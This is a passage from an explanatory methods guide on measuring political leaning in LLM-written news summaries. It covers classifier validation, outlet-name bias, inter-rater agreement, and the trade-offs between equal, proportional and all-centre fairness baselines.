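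LLMs also assign political leanings to articles that seem unlikely to have one. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026), which covers news about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, a *Guardian* feature about a member of the Sami people smoking fish received both left and centre labels, and a photo essay on the Finnish–Russian border received both centre and right labels.

One remedy is to filter out non-political text first. Volf and Simko had assumed that the articles in a large news dataset were political, but a filter marked most of them as non-political, and a manual check showed that it was usually right. They removed those articles because their classifier would otherwise have learned to label non-political text as left or right. But the filter selects by topic, so it would probably remove the bakery sentence and keep the senate vote, which is about politics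 but takes no side.

A fourth class for text that takes no side would cover both. The wage summary would then be 0.30 left, 0 centre, 0.20 right and 0.50 no leaning. Of the sentences that do lean, 60% are left and 40% right, but the large centre share had made this difference easy to miss. Volf and Simko suggest that future classifiers include a "non-political" class and a "mixed" class for texts that support both sides. A trained classifier would need new examples for each class, whereas an LLM judge only needs a longer list of labels.

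Whether to use the extra class depends on the purpose of the analysis. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) uses a single neutral class for non-political texts and for political texts without an evident stance. This works well because the analysis covers only left- and right-leaning documents. In FairNews, the size of the centre share is one of the main results, so it matters which texts the centre class contains.

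Other researchers use a continuous scale instead of classes. Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026) built a model that places German texts between −1 (left) and +1 (right), described in *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*. A filter first removes any text with a political score below 0.8, because non-political articles would pull a newspaper's average toward the centre. A classifier then estimates how well each remaining text fits each of six parties.

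To turn six scores into one, Schneider and colleagues give each party an arrow on a semicircle. The Left Party points to −90 degrees, the economically liberal FDP to 0 and the far-right AfD to +90. They place the other parties by comparing their answers in an official online voting guide. On a scale where 0 is full agreement and 1 is full disagreement, the Greens are 0.208 from the Left Party and 0.547 from the FDP, so their angle is:

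−90 × 0.547 ÷ (0.547 + 0.208) ≈ −65 degrees

The model multiplies each party's arrow by the text's score for that party, adds the arrows and divides the angle of the sum by 90. Schneider and colleagues demonstrate this with a sentence calling for good daycare, all-day schools and flexible working. Its highest score is 0.45 for the FDP, but the Greens (0.28) and the Social Democrats (0.27) pull the sum to about 30 degrees left of centre, which gives a final score of −0.33.

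A scale like this shows how far a text leans, which three classes cannot do, but it does not distinguish a balanced text from a moderate one. A text that fits the Greens and the conservative CDU equally well gets about −0.15, close to the 0 of a text that fits only the FDP. If a text fits only the Left Party and the AfD, and fits them equally well, the arrows cancel out and there is no angle to measure. Trhlik and Stenetorp's score, the confidence in right minus the confidence in left, has the same limitation. It is zero both for a text that the classifier labels centre with full confidence and for one to which it assigns equal confidence in left and right.

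Scoring separately how far the text supports the left and how far it supports the right would avoid this. A plain factual summary would score low on both, an even-handed one would score high on both, and a slanted one would score high on only one. Volf and Simko also mention this option. The party classifier that Schneider and colleagues trained already works similarly, since its six scores are independent and need not add up to one (in the daycare example, they add up to 1.11). The model loses the information about balance only when it combines these scores into a single angle.

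## Testing the classifier before trusting its counts

If a classifier labels half of a model's summaries as right-leaning, the result may reflect the model's leaning or the classifier's errors, and the proportions alone can't show which. A published accuracy figure only partly settles this, because it is usually measured on news articles, often from the same outlets as the training articles. Generated summaries are shorter, and the classifier was not trained on the model's writing.

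### Articles from unseen outlets

In 2020, Baly and colleagues measured how much it matters whether a classifier was trained on articles from the outlet it is tested on. They trained classifiers on two splits of their AllSides articles and tested both versions on the same 1,200 articles, 100 from each of twelve outlets. In the random split, the training data included other articles from those outlets, while in the media-based split it included none.

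| | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, media-based split |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.8% | 36.8% |
| LSTM (an older type of neural network) | 66.2% | 32.3% |
| Giving every article the most common label | 41.7% | 41.7% |

On unseen outlets, BERT did worse than a program that gives every article the same label.

BERT had probably learned to recognise outlets. About 97% of the articles had their outlet's usual label, so a program that can identify the outlet can usually predict the label without using the article's political content. Baly and colleagues had removed the names of outlets and authors, but each outlet's habits of style remained. When they trained BERT to predict which of 73 outlets an article came from instead, it was right 80.1% of the time. Giving each article the usual label of its predicted outlet would be right for roughly 78% of articles (0.801 × 0.969), which is close to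 BERT's score on the random split. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different test articles.

Baly and colleagues then tried to break the link between style and label. They trained BERT on groups of three articles: an anchor, an article with the same leaning from a different outlet, and an article with a different leaning from the anchor's own outlet. BERT turns each article into a list of numbers, and the training reduces this quantity, called the triplet loss:

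loss = max(distance from anchor to same leaning − distance from anchor to same outlet + margin, 0)

The loss is zero when the article that shares the anchor's politics is at least the margin closer to the anchor than the article that shares its outlet. Training with this loss raised accuracy on unseen outlets to 51.4%. Adding information about each outlet's Twitter followers raised it to 72.0%, but this can't help classify a summary because a summary has no followers.

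A language model is like an outlet the classifier did not see in training, so the media-based figure is the relevant one. Bucket Research's model card includes no test results, so the FairNews classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar writing could be near 37%, near 51% or something else. Summaries may also copy phrases from their sources, and a classifier that has learned a right-rated outlet's style could label those phrases right-leaning even when the content is only a list of dates.

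Newer models do better on the same collection. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o full articles without the outlet's name and without any training examples, and its labels matched the reference labels 62% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-3.5. However, the collection has been public since 2020, so GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the articles.

Volf and Simko found that the existing classifiers they tested, including the one in FairNews, still had problems with unfamiliar text. They also checked whether any articles appeared in more than one of their datasets, because a classifier tested on articles it was trained on will get an inflated score. Any test of a classifier on public news data needs the same check.

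Articles are also longer than summaries. With the same prompt, GPT-4o's agreement with outlet ratings fell from 62% on full articles to 45% on snippets averaging 77 words. The snippets came from a different and partly newer collection, so length may not explain the whole drop. Still, a test on full articles is a poor guide to accuracy on 100-word summaries, and a worse one for single sentences.

### Agreement with reference labels

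The most common check compares a classifier's labels with existing ones. Kennedy and colleagues did this with nine language models and 12,000 articles from Baly and colleagues' collection, a third of them labelled left, a third centre and a third right. They reported accuracy, the share of labels that match, and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

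Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each kept its own mix of labels but assigned them at random. When the reference labels are balanced across the three classes, chance agreement is always one third, even for a model that labels everything centre. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest accuracy, 0.480, so its kappa is (0.480 − 0.333) ÷ 0.667, or about 0.22.

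| Model | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.480 | 0.221 |
| GPT-5 | 0.475 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.470 | 0.205 |
| Grok 4 | 0.429 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.408 | 0.112 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.396 | 0.094 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.373 | 0.060 |
| Phi 4 mini | 0.354 | 0.031 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.335 | 0.003 |

The accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro and the kappa for Grok 4 are calculated from the formula.

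With balanced labels, kappa ranks the models as accuracy does. It becomes more useful when one class dominates. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) used Llama 3.1 to detect particular frames in news about a disease outbreak. For one frame, the model's answers matched a researcher's on 81% of articles, but kappa was 0.24. The model's precision (0.26) and recall (0.50) for that frame imply that the frame appeared in about one article in ten, so a program that never reported it would have been right about 90% of the time.

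The same thing can happen with summaries. If human readers label 80% of a model's summaries centre, a judge that labels every summary centre will have an accuracy of 80% and a kappa of 0.

The main error Kennedy and colleagues found was overuse of the centre label. All five commercial models (they count DeepSeek as one) applied it to far too many articles. Ministral 3, Phi 4 mini and Qwen 3 overused it less, while Llama 3.1 tended to place articles too far to the right. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training may cause the overuse of centre by making models cautious about taking sides.

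In FairNews, the classifier labelled less than a third of the output of all thirteen models as centre. An LLM judge with the tendencies that Kennedy and colleagues describe could produce a surplus of centre labels for the same summaries.

The reference labels may explain part of the low agreement, since most of them probably describe the outlet rather than the article. In the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, many neutral articles came from partisan outlets, so even a judge that labeled every article correctly could match at most about 75% of the outlet ratings.

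*Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) indirectly supports the same conclusion. It tested how accurately language models could identify the political leaning of whole outlets, and accuracy fell when the prompt also included articles from the outlet. A single article is weak evidence of its publisher's leaning, so inferring an article's leaning from its publisher should also be unreliable.

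The labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Two trained researchers on Wang's team matched the outlet ratings on 90% and 82% of their 60 snippets, while GPT-4o matched them on 49%. The text evidently contained most of the information needed to recover the outlet's rating, at least for readers who knew what to look for. The snippets may have been unusually easy, since they came from AllSides roundups that place left, centre and right outlets side by side. The researchers may also have benefited from knowing this design. Online participants, who did not know it, matched only 47% of the ratings.

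In Kennedy and colleagues' test, four of the five commercial models largely agreed with one another, while DeepSeek differed. That agreement does not show that the four were right. They may have classified the articles correctly where the dataset's labels were wrong, or they may all tend to avoid the categories "left" and "right". A better test would use texts whose leaning is less disputed.

### Summaries written to lean

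A researcher can create such texts by asking a model to slant them. Kennedy and colleagues had each of the nine models write four summaries, each about 100 tokens long, of every article in a separate balanced set of 1,000. One prompt asked for a faithful summary, and the other three asked for a centrist, left or right perspective. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled all the summaries.

The table gives the share of summaries that received the label the prompt had asked for.

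| Writer | Left prompt | Right prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.953 | 0.834 |
| GPT-5 | 0.888 | 0.605 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.845 | 0.613 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.724 | 0.170 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.644 | 0.527 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.519 | 0.324 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.118 | 0.068 |

The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, gave the intended label to at most a quarter of each model's left summaries and at most a tenth of its right summaries for the other two models, Llama 3.1 and Phi 4 mini. It gave very few summaries the opposite label, so it seldom confuses left with right.

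All nine models scored higher with the left prompt than with the right one. Kennedy and colleagues attribute the low scores for right-leaning summaries to the models that wrote them, but the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, could also cause this gap. Suppose it needs stronger wording to label a text right than to label one left. Grok 4 might write summaries slanted strongly enough to pass both thresholds, while Ministral 3 might write milder ones that pass only the threshold for left. Grok 4 would then have a small gap and Ministral 3 a large one, even if each model slanted its text equally in both directions.

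Separating the two explanations requires left and right texts of equal strength. A researcher could collect statements by Democratic and Republican politicians about the same bills and ask human raters from both sides to pick pairs that are equally partisan. If the judge labels 90% of the Democratic statements correctly but only 70% of the Republican ones, it causes at least part of the gap. If it is equally accurate on both, the gap probably comes from the writers. Labelling the steered summaries with a second judge would also help, although two judges can share the same error.

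Finding the cause is even harder when each model judges its own writing. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), eight models wrote texts from a given perspective, such as a Democratic one, and then assessed the leaning of their own texts without being told how they were produced. The results favoured Democratic over Republican positions. The models may have written weaker Republican texts or been less likely to recognise them as Republican. Gemini 3 Pro also judged its own summaries, so its row in the table deserves less weight than the others.

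The results for the other two prompts are easy to misread. With the centrist prompt, 89% to 97% of summaries were labelled centre, but a judge that labelled every text centre would produce a figure of 100%. With the faithful prompt, a summary counted as correct if its label matched the source article's, and the five commercial models scored between 0.41 and 0.44. Most of the mismatch was probably there before any model wrote a summary, because Gemini 3 Pro matched the labels of full articles only 47% of the time.

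### Errors that favour one side

Accuracy and kappa count errors without regard to their direction, and for leaning proportions the direction is what matters most. Suppose human readers label 150 summaries, 50 in each class, and the researcher compares two invented classifiers with them:

| Readers' label | Classifier A: left / centre / right | Classifier B: left / centre / right |
|---|---|---|
| Left (50) | 35 / 15 / 0 | 35 / 15 / 0 |
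| Centre (50) | 8 / 35 / 7 | 0 / 20 / 30 |
| Right (50) | 0 / 15 / 35 | 0 / 0 / 50 |
| Total | 43 / 65 / 42 | 35 / 35 / 80 |

Both classifiers label 105 summaries correctly, so both have an accuracy of 0.70 and a kappa of 0.55. Classifier A labels slightly too many summaries as centre and about equal numbers as left and right. Classifier B labels 53% of the summaries as right-leaning, while the readers labelled only a third that way.

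Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, looked for errors of this kind in GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. One of their datasets has 1,022 triplets, each with a left, a centre and a right article on the same event. GPT-3.5 labelled 60.5% of the left articles centre, and the share was about six percentage points lower for right articles. A judge like this will label more summaries right than left in a balanced set.

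Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 has left-leaning views, presumably reasoning that left articles look normal to a left-leaning reader. They assume that the errors come from bias and not from a general inability to judge the articles. Another possible cause is that the slanted sentences in left articles tend to come late in their own data, which could make the slant harder to detect. For checking a classifier, the cause matters less than the size and direction of the error.

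The direction also varied by topic. On articles critical of immigration policy, GPT-3.5 labelled left articles centre more often than right ones, by 29 percentage points. On media coverage of the Trump administration, it labelled right articles centre more often, by 58 points. The overall difference of six points does not show either gap. If a test contains many stories about one topic, the researcher needs to check the classifier on that topic.

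Lin and colleagues' attempts to fix the problem show how a better score can be misleading. They trained GPT-3.5 further on 300 labelled articles, 100 from each class. The share of left and right articles that it recognised as slanted rose from 15% to 90%, but it now labelled centre articles left more often than right, by 68 percentage points. Adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for unbiased answers had the opposite effect. The difference between left and right errors shrank to one point, but the share of slanted articles that the model recognised fell to 7%, and a classifier that rarely finds a lean will show little difference between the two sides.

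The same study also had GPT-3.5 continue news articles from their opening words, then classified the continuations in several ways. GPT-3.5 itself labelled about 70% of this text centre, compared with about 15% for the other methods. The labelling prompt also affected which lean GPT-3.5 found more often. For continuations of 40-token openings, it labelled 81% of the texts it judged to have a lean as right-leaning. When it was given the same continuations with a left, a centre and a right article on the same event for comparison, it labelled 54% of those it judged to have a lean as left-leaning.

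GPT-4o, a later model, shows signs of a similar asymmetry. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with 60 snippets, it recognised 56% of the right-leaning snippets and 44% of the left-leaning ones, counting each snippet once for every participant who read it. With only 20 snippets per class, the difference could be chance, but it is in the same direction as GPT-3.5's errors. The online participants' own first labels were more even. They recognised 40% of the right-leaning snippets and 36% of the left-leaning ones.

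### Outlet names as a shortcut

A judge can also score well by recognising the publisher. When Wang and colleagues added a list of outlets and their usual leanings to the prompt, GPT-4o's agreement with the reference labels rose from 62% to 68%, presumably because some articles mention their own publisher. This prompt scored highest of those they tried, but it would be one of the worst for labelling summaries, since a neutral sentence that begins "Fox News reported" could be labelled right-leaning.

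Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this directly by changing only the name of the outlet. They used 4,500 articles from Baly and colleagues' collection and 1,273 from another dataset, and attributed each to nine outlets in turn, three from each side and three from the centre. Six models labelled every version, as well as one with no outlet name. With left counted as −1, centre as 0 and right as +1, the effect of a name is:

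shift = label with the name − label without it

An article whose label changes from centre to right when "Breitbart News" appears above it has a shift of +1. On average, all six models' labels moved toward the named outlet's known leaning. GPT-4.1's labels moved less than the others', though in a consistent direction. Larger models were generally more sensitive to outlet names than smaller ones, so using a more capable model as the classifier does not necessarily make its labels more reliable.

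Invented outlet names also affected the labels. Park and Kim made up names by combining parts of real ones and checked that no such outlets existed. Names that sounded politically right-leaning moved Qwen 2.5's labels by 0.45 on average and Llama 3.3's by 0.19. Removing only the names of known outlets from the text is therefore not enough, because the name of a small or unfamiliar publisher can also influence the label.

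Articles without a strong slant were the most easily affected, which is a particular concern for summaries because they often have little political signal. The outlet's name can also affect the model that writes the summary. Park and Kim found that attributing the source article to different outlets changed the shares of people and organisations that the summaries described positively, negatively or neutrally.

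A name-swap test on the output takes little work. Suppose a summary of the minimum-wage story contains the sentence "HuffPost reported that the law will take effect in January." The researcher has the classifier label the summary as written, then with "Fox News" in place of "HuffPost", and then with "a news outlet". If the label changes, the classifier is responding to the name. Repeating this for a few dozen summaries shows whether the problem is common.

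If a judge fails, a different prompt may help. Park and Kim had GPT-4.1 rewrite the judging prompt repeatedly until outlet names had less influence. The final version gave the judge an explicitly neutral role and made it assess specific signs of bias before choosing a label. Qwen 2.5's score fell from 0.53 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the size of the shifts with how consistently they follow the outlets' leanings. Replacing the names is simpler, and it also works for trained classifiers, which have no prompt.

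### Human labels on the summaries themselves

All the checks so far can use existing articles or specially written texts. A classifier can pass them and still mislabel the summaries in the actual test. The remaining check, which researchers often skip, is to have people label a sample of those summaries. Kennedy and colleagues had no human labels for their generated text and acknowledge that their results depend on Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. Huang and colleagues also relied on automatic labels. Park and Kim did ask people about the effect of outlet names on summaries, but they used only five annotators and ten articles.

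The kappa between human raters is worth reporting because it helps readers interpret the classifier's score. A kappa of 0.55 between the classifier and human labels is good if the raters reach only 0.60 with one another, but less good if they reach 0.87, as the two researchers in Wang and colleagues' study did.

The sample should be random and include every model in the test. If the leaning proportions are based on counts of sentences, the raters should label individual sentences, with the rest of the summary visible. They should not know which model wrote a text. Three raters who each take a minute per summary would need seven and a half hours in total to label 150 short summaries. If the classifier rarely assigns one of its labels, researchers can add more summaries that it gave that label, as long as they record these separately from the random sample.

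Showing raters the classifier's labels before they give their own would inflate its score. In Wang and colleagues' study, participants' agreement with GPT-4o rose from 61% to 72% after they saw its answers, while their agreement with the outlet ratings stayed at 47%.

Raters' training also matters. Before seeing any machine labels, these participants agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The majority label from three untrained raters may therefore differ from that of another three. Raters who come from different political camps and have practised on borderline examples provide a more reliable standard for testing the classifier.

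The test should produce a confusion matrix for each model and one for the whole sample. A classifier might handle one model's plain paragraphs well but label another's short bullet points as right-leaning too often, which would make the second model look further right than the first. The matrices also provide the error rates needed to correct the proportion of outputs assigned to each leaning.

If the classifier does badly, the researcher can instead estimate the leaning proportions from the raters' labels for the random sample, though with a wider margin of error.

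## Choosing the baseline: one third each or something else

Once the classifier has passed its checks, the researcher needs a baseline for the shares of output it labels left, centre and right. Suppose a model's output is 25% left, 50% centre and 25% right. It has too much centre if the baseline is one third each, but too little if the baseline is a set of source articles that are 60% centre. If every sentence should be neutral, half of the output is slanted. Because the verdict depends on the baseline, researchers should choose one before they see any results.

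### One third each

The uniform baseline comes from the idea of fairness between groups of people. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, studied programs that summarise thousands of tweets by selecting fifty of them. Their equal representation rule gives each group of users the same number of places. A tweet in the summary gets far more exposure than one left out, so groups whose tweets are equally good should get equal exposure. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, applied the idea to summaries that a model writes in its own words and named it "equal fairness". With three groups, each should get a third of the summary, whatever its share of the source.

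A baseline of one third each is appealing for news because someone who reads only the summary should hear from each side about equally. It also sets the same target for every event.

The argument depends on the groups' texts being equally good. Dash and colleagues checked this by counting informative words and measuring how much each tweet overlapped with human-written summaries, and found little difference between groups. An outlet rating doesn't measure whether the articles are equally good. If one outlet had a reporter at the signing of the minimum-wage law and another rewrote a press release, a good summary would probably take more from the reporter's article.

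The uniform baseline is a bigger problem when one side is wrong. Journalists use the term "false balance" for giving two positions equal room when the evidence for them is unequal. Suppose the left article reports that the wage law covers 400,000 workers, which matches the state's payroll records, and the right article quotes a campaigner who puts the number at 40,000. A summary that gives both figures equal space misleads readers but scores well against the uniform baseline.

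Huang and colleagues evidently saw this risk. One of the prompts they tested for reducing bias includes the instruction "do not artificially equalise perspectives that are not equally emphasised". A model that follows it could score worse on their equal-fairness measure. They also had a language model choose the fairest of several summaries, instructing it to look for both equal representation and emphasis that matches the sources. No summary can meet both criteria when an event has five articles from the left and two from the right.

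Another problem is that the uniform baseline treats centre as a third camp. Left and right have supporters who might complain about being left out, but it is hard to see who is wronged if 20% or 60% of a summary's sentences are neutral instead of 33%.

Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Whom?*, used a looser rule. They made 15-tweet summaries with different mixtures from 50 tweets about the 2016 US election, of which 17 were pro-Democratic, 17 pro-Republican and 16 neutral. They classed one mixture, with six tweets from each side and three neutral ones, as very fair. In another batch, where each summary had five neutral tweets, they gave the same label to six-four splits between the two sides. So left and right had to be roughly equal, but the neutral share could vary.

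Comparing the left share with the right share, and reporting the centre share separately, is a better way to measure which side a model favours than using a baseline of one third each.

Counting each group's share of a summary may not capture what readers mean by fair. Shandilya and colleagues asked six people to judge summaries and give their reasons. They could tell fair summaries from unfair ones, but their reasons depended on the topic. Sometimes their judgements matched each group's share, and sometimes they depended more on how well the summary covered the range of opinions.

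### The proportions of the input

Dash and colleagues also describe proportional representation, in which each group's share of the summary matches its share of the input. Zhang and colleagues call this "ratio fairness" and use it in their experiments, arguing that a summary should compress its source while keeping the original distribution.

Equal and proportional representation can produce very different summaries. In one set of 2,120 election tweets, 62% were pro-Republican, 31% pro-Democratic and 7% neutral. Neutral tweets would get 16 or 17 of the 50 places in a summary under equal representation, but only three or four under proportional representation. Dash and colleagues did not recommend either rule over the other, since different applications may need different kinds of fairness.

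With balanced input, both rules give one third each as long as the researcher counts articles by outlet rating. They give different targets when the researcher measures the input in another way. Zhang and colleagues count words or parts of words, so for the three wage articles with 300, 500 and 1,200 words, their target would be 0.15 left, 0.25 centre and 0.60 right. A summary divided into equal thirds would then under-represent the right.

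Exact matches are rare, so both teams allow some tolerance. Dash and colleagues borrow a rule that US regulators use to detect discrimination in hiring. A group is under-represented if its selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. One program, LexRank, chose 27 of 1,309 pro-Republican tweets (2.1%), 20 of 658 pro-Democratic tweets (3.0%) and 3 of 153 neutral ones (2.0%). The threshold is therefore 2.4%, so pro-Republican tweets are under-represented under this rule even though they make up 54% of the summary.

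Zhang and colleagues call a summary unfair if any group's share is less than 0.8 times its share of the source. When the source is split equally among three classes, each class therefore needs at least 0.27 of the summary. A six-sentence summary can meet this only with two sentences from each class, because a single sentence is 0.17 of the summary. The rule classed 74% of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews as unfair. Human-written summaries also did badly on the team's measures, so the rule may be measuring something other than bias.

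One reason is that good summaries drop the repetition found in their sources. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two thirds of a product's reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the negative third covers four different ones. A summary that matches these proportions has to repeat the praise or leave out some of the complaints.

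The content that news articles repeat is mostly plain fact. Suppose the three wage articles share the same four sentences of fact. The left article adds four left-leaning statements, the centre article four more facts and the right article four right-leaning statements. Of the 24 source sentences, 16 (67%) are neutral. A summary that includes every distinct point once has 16 sentences, of which eight (50%) are neutral. The summary leaves out only repetition, yet its share of neutral sentences is 17 percentage points lower than that of its sources. Someone comparing the two could easily mistake the drop for polarisation.

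Li and colleagues add that a single sentence can express proportions by using words like "most" or "a few", which makes counting sentences misleading. Their alternative, Equal Coverage, needs no left, centre or right label for the summary. A second language model estimates how likely each source article is to support each summary sentence. The average for a group of articles is its coverage, and the measure is:

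Equal Coverage = average over the groups of |coverage of all articles − coverage of the group|

A lower score means a fairer summary. A summary of three facts that appear in all three wage articles would score 0 with an accurate model, because every article supports every sentence. The same summary would fail against the uniform baseline of one third each, because it would be classed as 100% centre.

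### The equality gap and ratio fairness

FairNews has one measure for each of the two rules. For equal fairness, Huang and colleagues classify the sentences of a summary and calculate the equality gap:

equality gap = largest share − smallest share

The gap is adapted from work by Olabisi and Agrawal, but its principle of equal representation comes from Dash and colleagues. A gap of 0 means that each political leaning has a one-third share.

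Ratio fairness follows the proportional representation of Dash and colleagues and takes its name from Zhang and colleagues. It compares the proportions of left, centre and right articles in the input with the classifier's three confidence scores for the whole summary. Because confidence scores are not proportions, an even-handed summary that the classifier confidently labels centre will count as far from a balanced input.

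Huang and colleagues measure this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work here means the share moved multiplied by how far it moves. If left is at position 0, centre at 1 and right at 2, moving a tenth of the total from left to right costs 0.1 × 2, or 0.2. For three classes, the distance is:

|left in output − left in input| + |(left + centre) in output − (left + centre) in input|

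The distance from the baseline depends on the positions assigned to left, centre and right. With the positions used here, a summary that is 0.15 left, 0.20 centre and 0.65 right is 0.183 + 0.317 = 0.50 away from equal thirds, which matches the figure in *When Bigger Isn't Better*.

A common alternative is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. It measures how much has to move but ignores how far. The table compares four outputs with equal thirds:

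| Output | Left / centre / right | Equality gap | Wasserstein | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All left | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| All centre | 0 / 1 / 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Half left, half right | 0.50 / 0 / 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The example above | 0.15 / 0.20 / 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

To turn an all-left output into equal thirds, one third has to move one step to centre and another third two steps to right, so the earth mover's distance is 0.33 + 0.67 = 1.0. For an all-centre output, one third has to move one step left and another third one step right, so the distance is 0.67. Total variation distance is the same in both cases because two thirds of the output has to move.

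The Wasserstein distance scores an all-left model as worse than an all-centre one, which most people would probably accept. But this ranking assumes that centre lies halfway between left and right. That makes sense for a moderate opinion but not for a sentence about when a law takes effect.

All three measures rate the output with no centre share as closer to fairness than the all-centre output. Anyone mainly worried about polarised summaries would rank the two outputs the other way round. The measures also don't show direction, since swapping the left and right shares leaves every score unchanged. The left, centre and right shares should always appear next to the score.

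When the input is uneven, a summary can't do well on both of the FairNews measures. Suppose an event has five left, two centre and two right articles (shares of 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22), and the ratio measure could use true shares instead of confidence scores. A summary split into equal thirds would have an equality gap of 0 but a Wasserstein distance of 0.33 from the input, while one that matched the input would have a gap of 0.33 and a distance of 0.

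Averaging scores over many summaries can hide a consistent lean, as Li and colleagues point out. Suppose model A's summaries are always 0.50 left, 0.33 centre and 0.17 right. Model B writes half of its summaries that way and half with left and right swapped. Both have an average gap of 0.33. Combining the shares from all events before calculating the gap still gives 0.33 for model A but almost zero for model B. Reporting both figures shows whether a model is unbalanced in one direction or just uneven from one summary to the next.

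A gap can also measure differences in how well a model treats each side, instead of how much space it gives them. *Polistemics* (2026) scores models' answers about political parties on criteria such as faithfulness and impartiality, then subtracts the lowest party's score from the highest. For German parties, the average gap was 4.7 percentage points for GPT, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. This approach requires no assumption about how much text each party should get, but someone has to define good treatment.

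### How the unit changes the target

If each summary gets one label, perfect balance may mean that all of them are labelled centre. The uniform baseline is then absurd, because to pass, a model has to slant two thirds of its summaries, one third to the left and one third to the right.

With sentence shares, one third each is at least possible for a fair summary, but only under special conditions. Assume that the classifier makes no mistakes and that nothing taken from the centre article leans. Let f be the fraction of the material from the left and right articles that is plain fact. Then:

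left share = space given to the left article × (1 − f)

right share = space given to the right article × (1 − f)

centre share = everything else

Suppose each article gets a third of the summary. If f is 0, the left, centre and right shares are one third each. If f is 0.5, they are 0.17, 0.67 and 0.17. In the second case, the summary still gives each source equal space and reports it accurately, but its equality gap is 0.50.

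A faithful summary would be one third left, one third centre and one third right only if each source gets equal space and every sentence from the left and right articles carries a leaning. Real news articles also contain many plain facts, which should count as centre, so a faithful summary should be more than one third centre if the sources get equal space. The centre shares in FairNews are all below one third, so plain facts cannot explain them unless the classifier labels facts as left or right.

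### All centre

If a summary should be neutral, as Lee and colleagues wanted, the ideal output is 100% centre. Someone who asks for a summary of three partisan articles probably wants to know what happened, and slanted wording doesn't help with that. This baseline also suits tests that give each summary one label.

Lee and colleagues did not use a political classifier. They measured slant by comparing each summary with the AllSides roundup of the same event:

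1. They removed every word of the summary that also appeared in the roundup.
2. They looked up the remaining words in a dictionary of emotional ratings and kept those that were clearly positive or negative.
3. They added up the ratings for arousal, which is how intense or agitated a word feels.

A higher total means more sensational wording than the roundup's. As a check on the measure, annotators read pairs of summaries and chose the more biased one. They came from outside the United States and considered themselves unbiased towards its parties. In 50 pairs with three annotators each, the majority's choice agreed with the measure 80% of the time.

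The comparison with the roundup matters because some news is grim however neutrally a journalist writes it. A report on a terror attack will contain words like "killed". Lee and colleagues ignore such words if they also appear in the roundup. FairNews also measures neutrality, as the share of sentences with neutral sentiment, but it does not adjust for the event, so a model could score badly just because the news was bad.

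The main objection to an all-centre baseline is that a model can meet it by leaving out the disagreement. The plain-fact summary of the wage law is 100% centre, but its readers won't learn why anyone opposed the law. The baseline therefore needs a separate check for missing content. Lee and colleagues measure how much of the roundup's wording the summary shares, as a rough check that it keeps the important information.

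A centre result can also come from a model that hardly engages with politics. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. The small model Gemma 3 1B scored near the centre, but the study warns against calling it centrist because, in its design, answers that ignore the content of the questions also score near the centre. Similarly, a summariser that writes vague sentences could get a high centre share without balancing opposing views.

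The standard of neutrality is a judgement too, because the roundups, like articles from centre outlets, depend on editorial decisions and may be slanted themselves.

### Shares set by the public or by the evidence

Zhang and colleagues' definition of fairness allows any target, not just equal or proportional shares, so a researcher could base the target on public opinion. If a poll found that 60% of the state's residents supported the wage law, 30% opposed it and 10% were unsure, the target might be 0.60 left, 0.10 centre and 0.30 right. A summary that met this target would reflect how the public divides, rather than the views of three outlets the researcher happened to pick.

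Basing the baseline on opinion polls has several problems. Poll results depend on the wording of the question and on who answers it. Support for a policy also doesn't reliably show political leaning, since many people who support a higher minimum wage are not on the left. Popular claims can be false, and readers are least likely to have heard minority arguments, which is a reason to give those arguments more space than their popularity would suggest.

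Basing the baseline on the evidence instead would address false balance directly. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which had language models judge the neutrality of articles in two online encyclopedias, takes a similar approach. Under its prompt, a neutral article should present all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally", avoid exaggerating fringe views and avoid stating seriously contested claims as facts.

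Weighting views by their support requires someone to decide, for each event, which views are significant and how much support each has. This is manageable for questions such as how many workers a law covers, where there are records to consult. Evidence can also inform a forecast of job losses, but it can't settle whether higher pay for many workers is worth some lost jobs, which is often what the left and right articles disagree about. There is also no obvious way to convert evidence into left, centre and right shares. Evidence works better as a separate check, in which people who know the subject read a sample of summaries and mark claims that got too much or too little weight.

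### The source baseline

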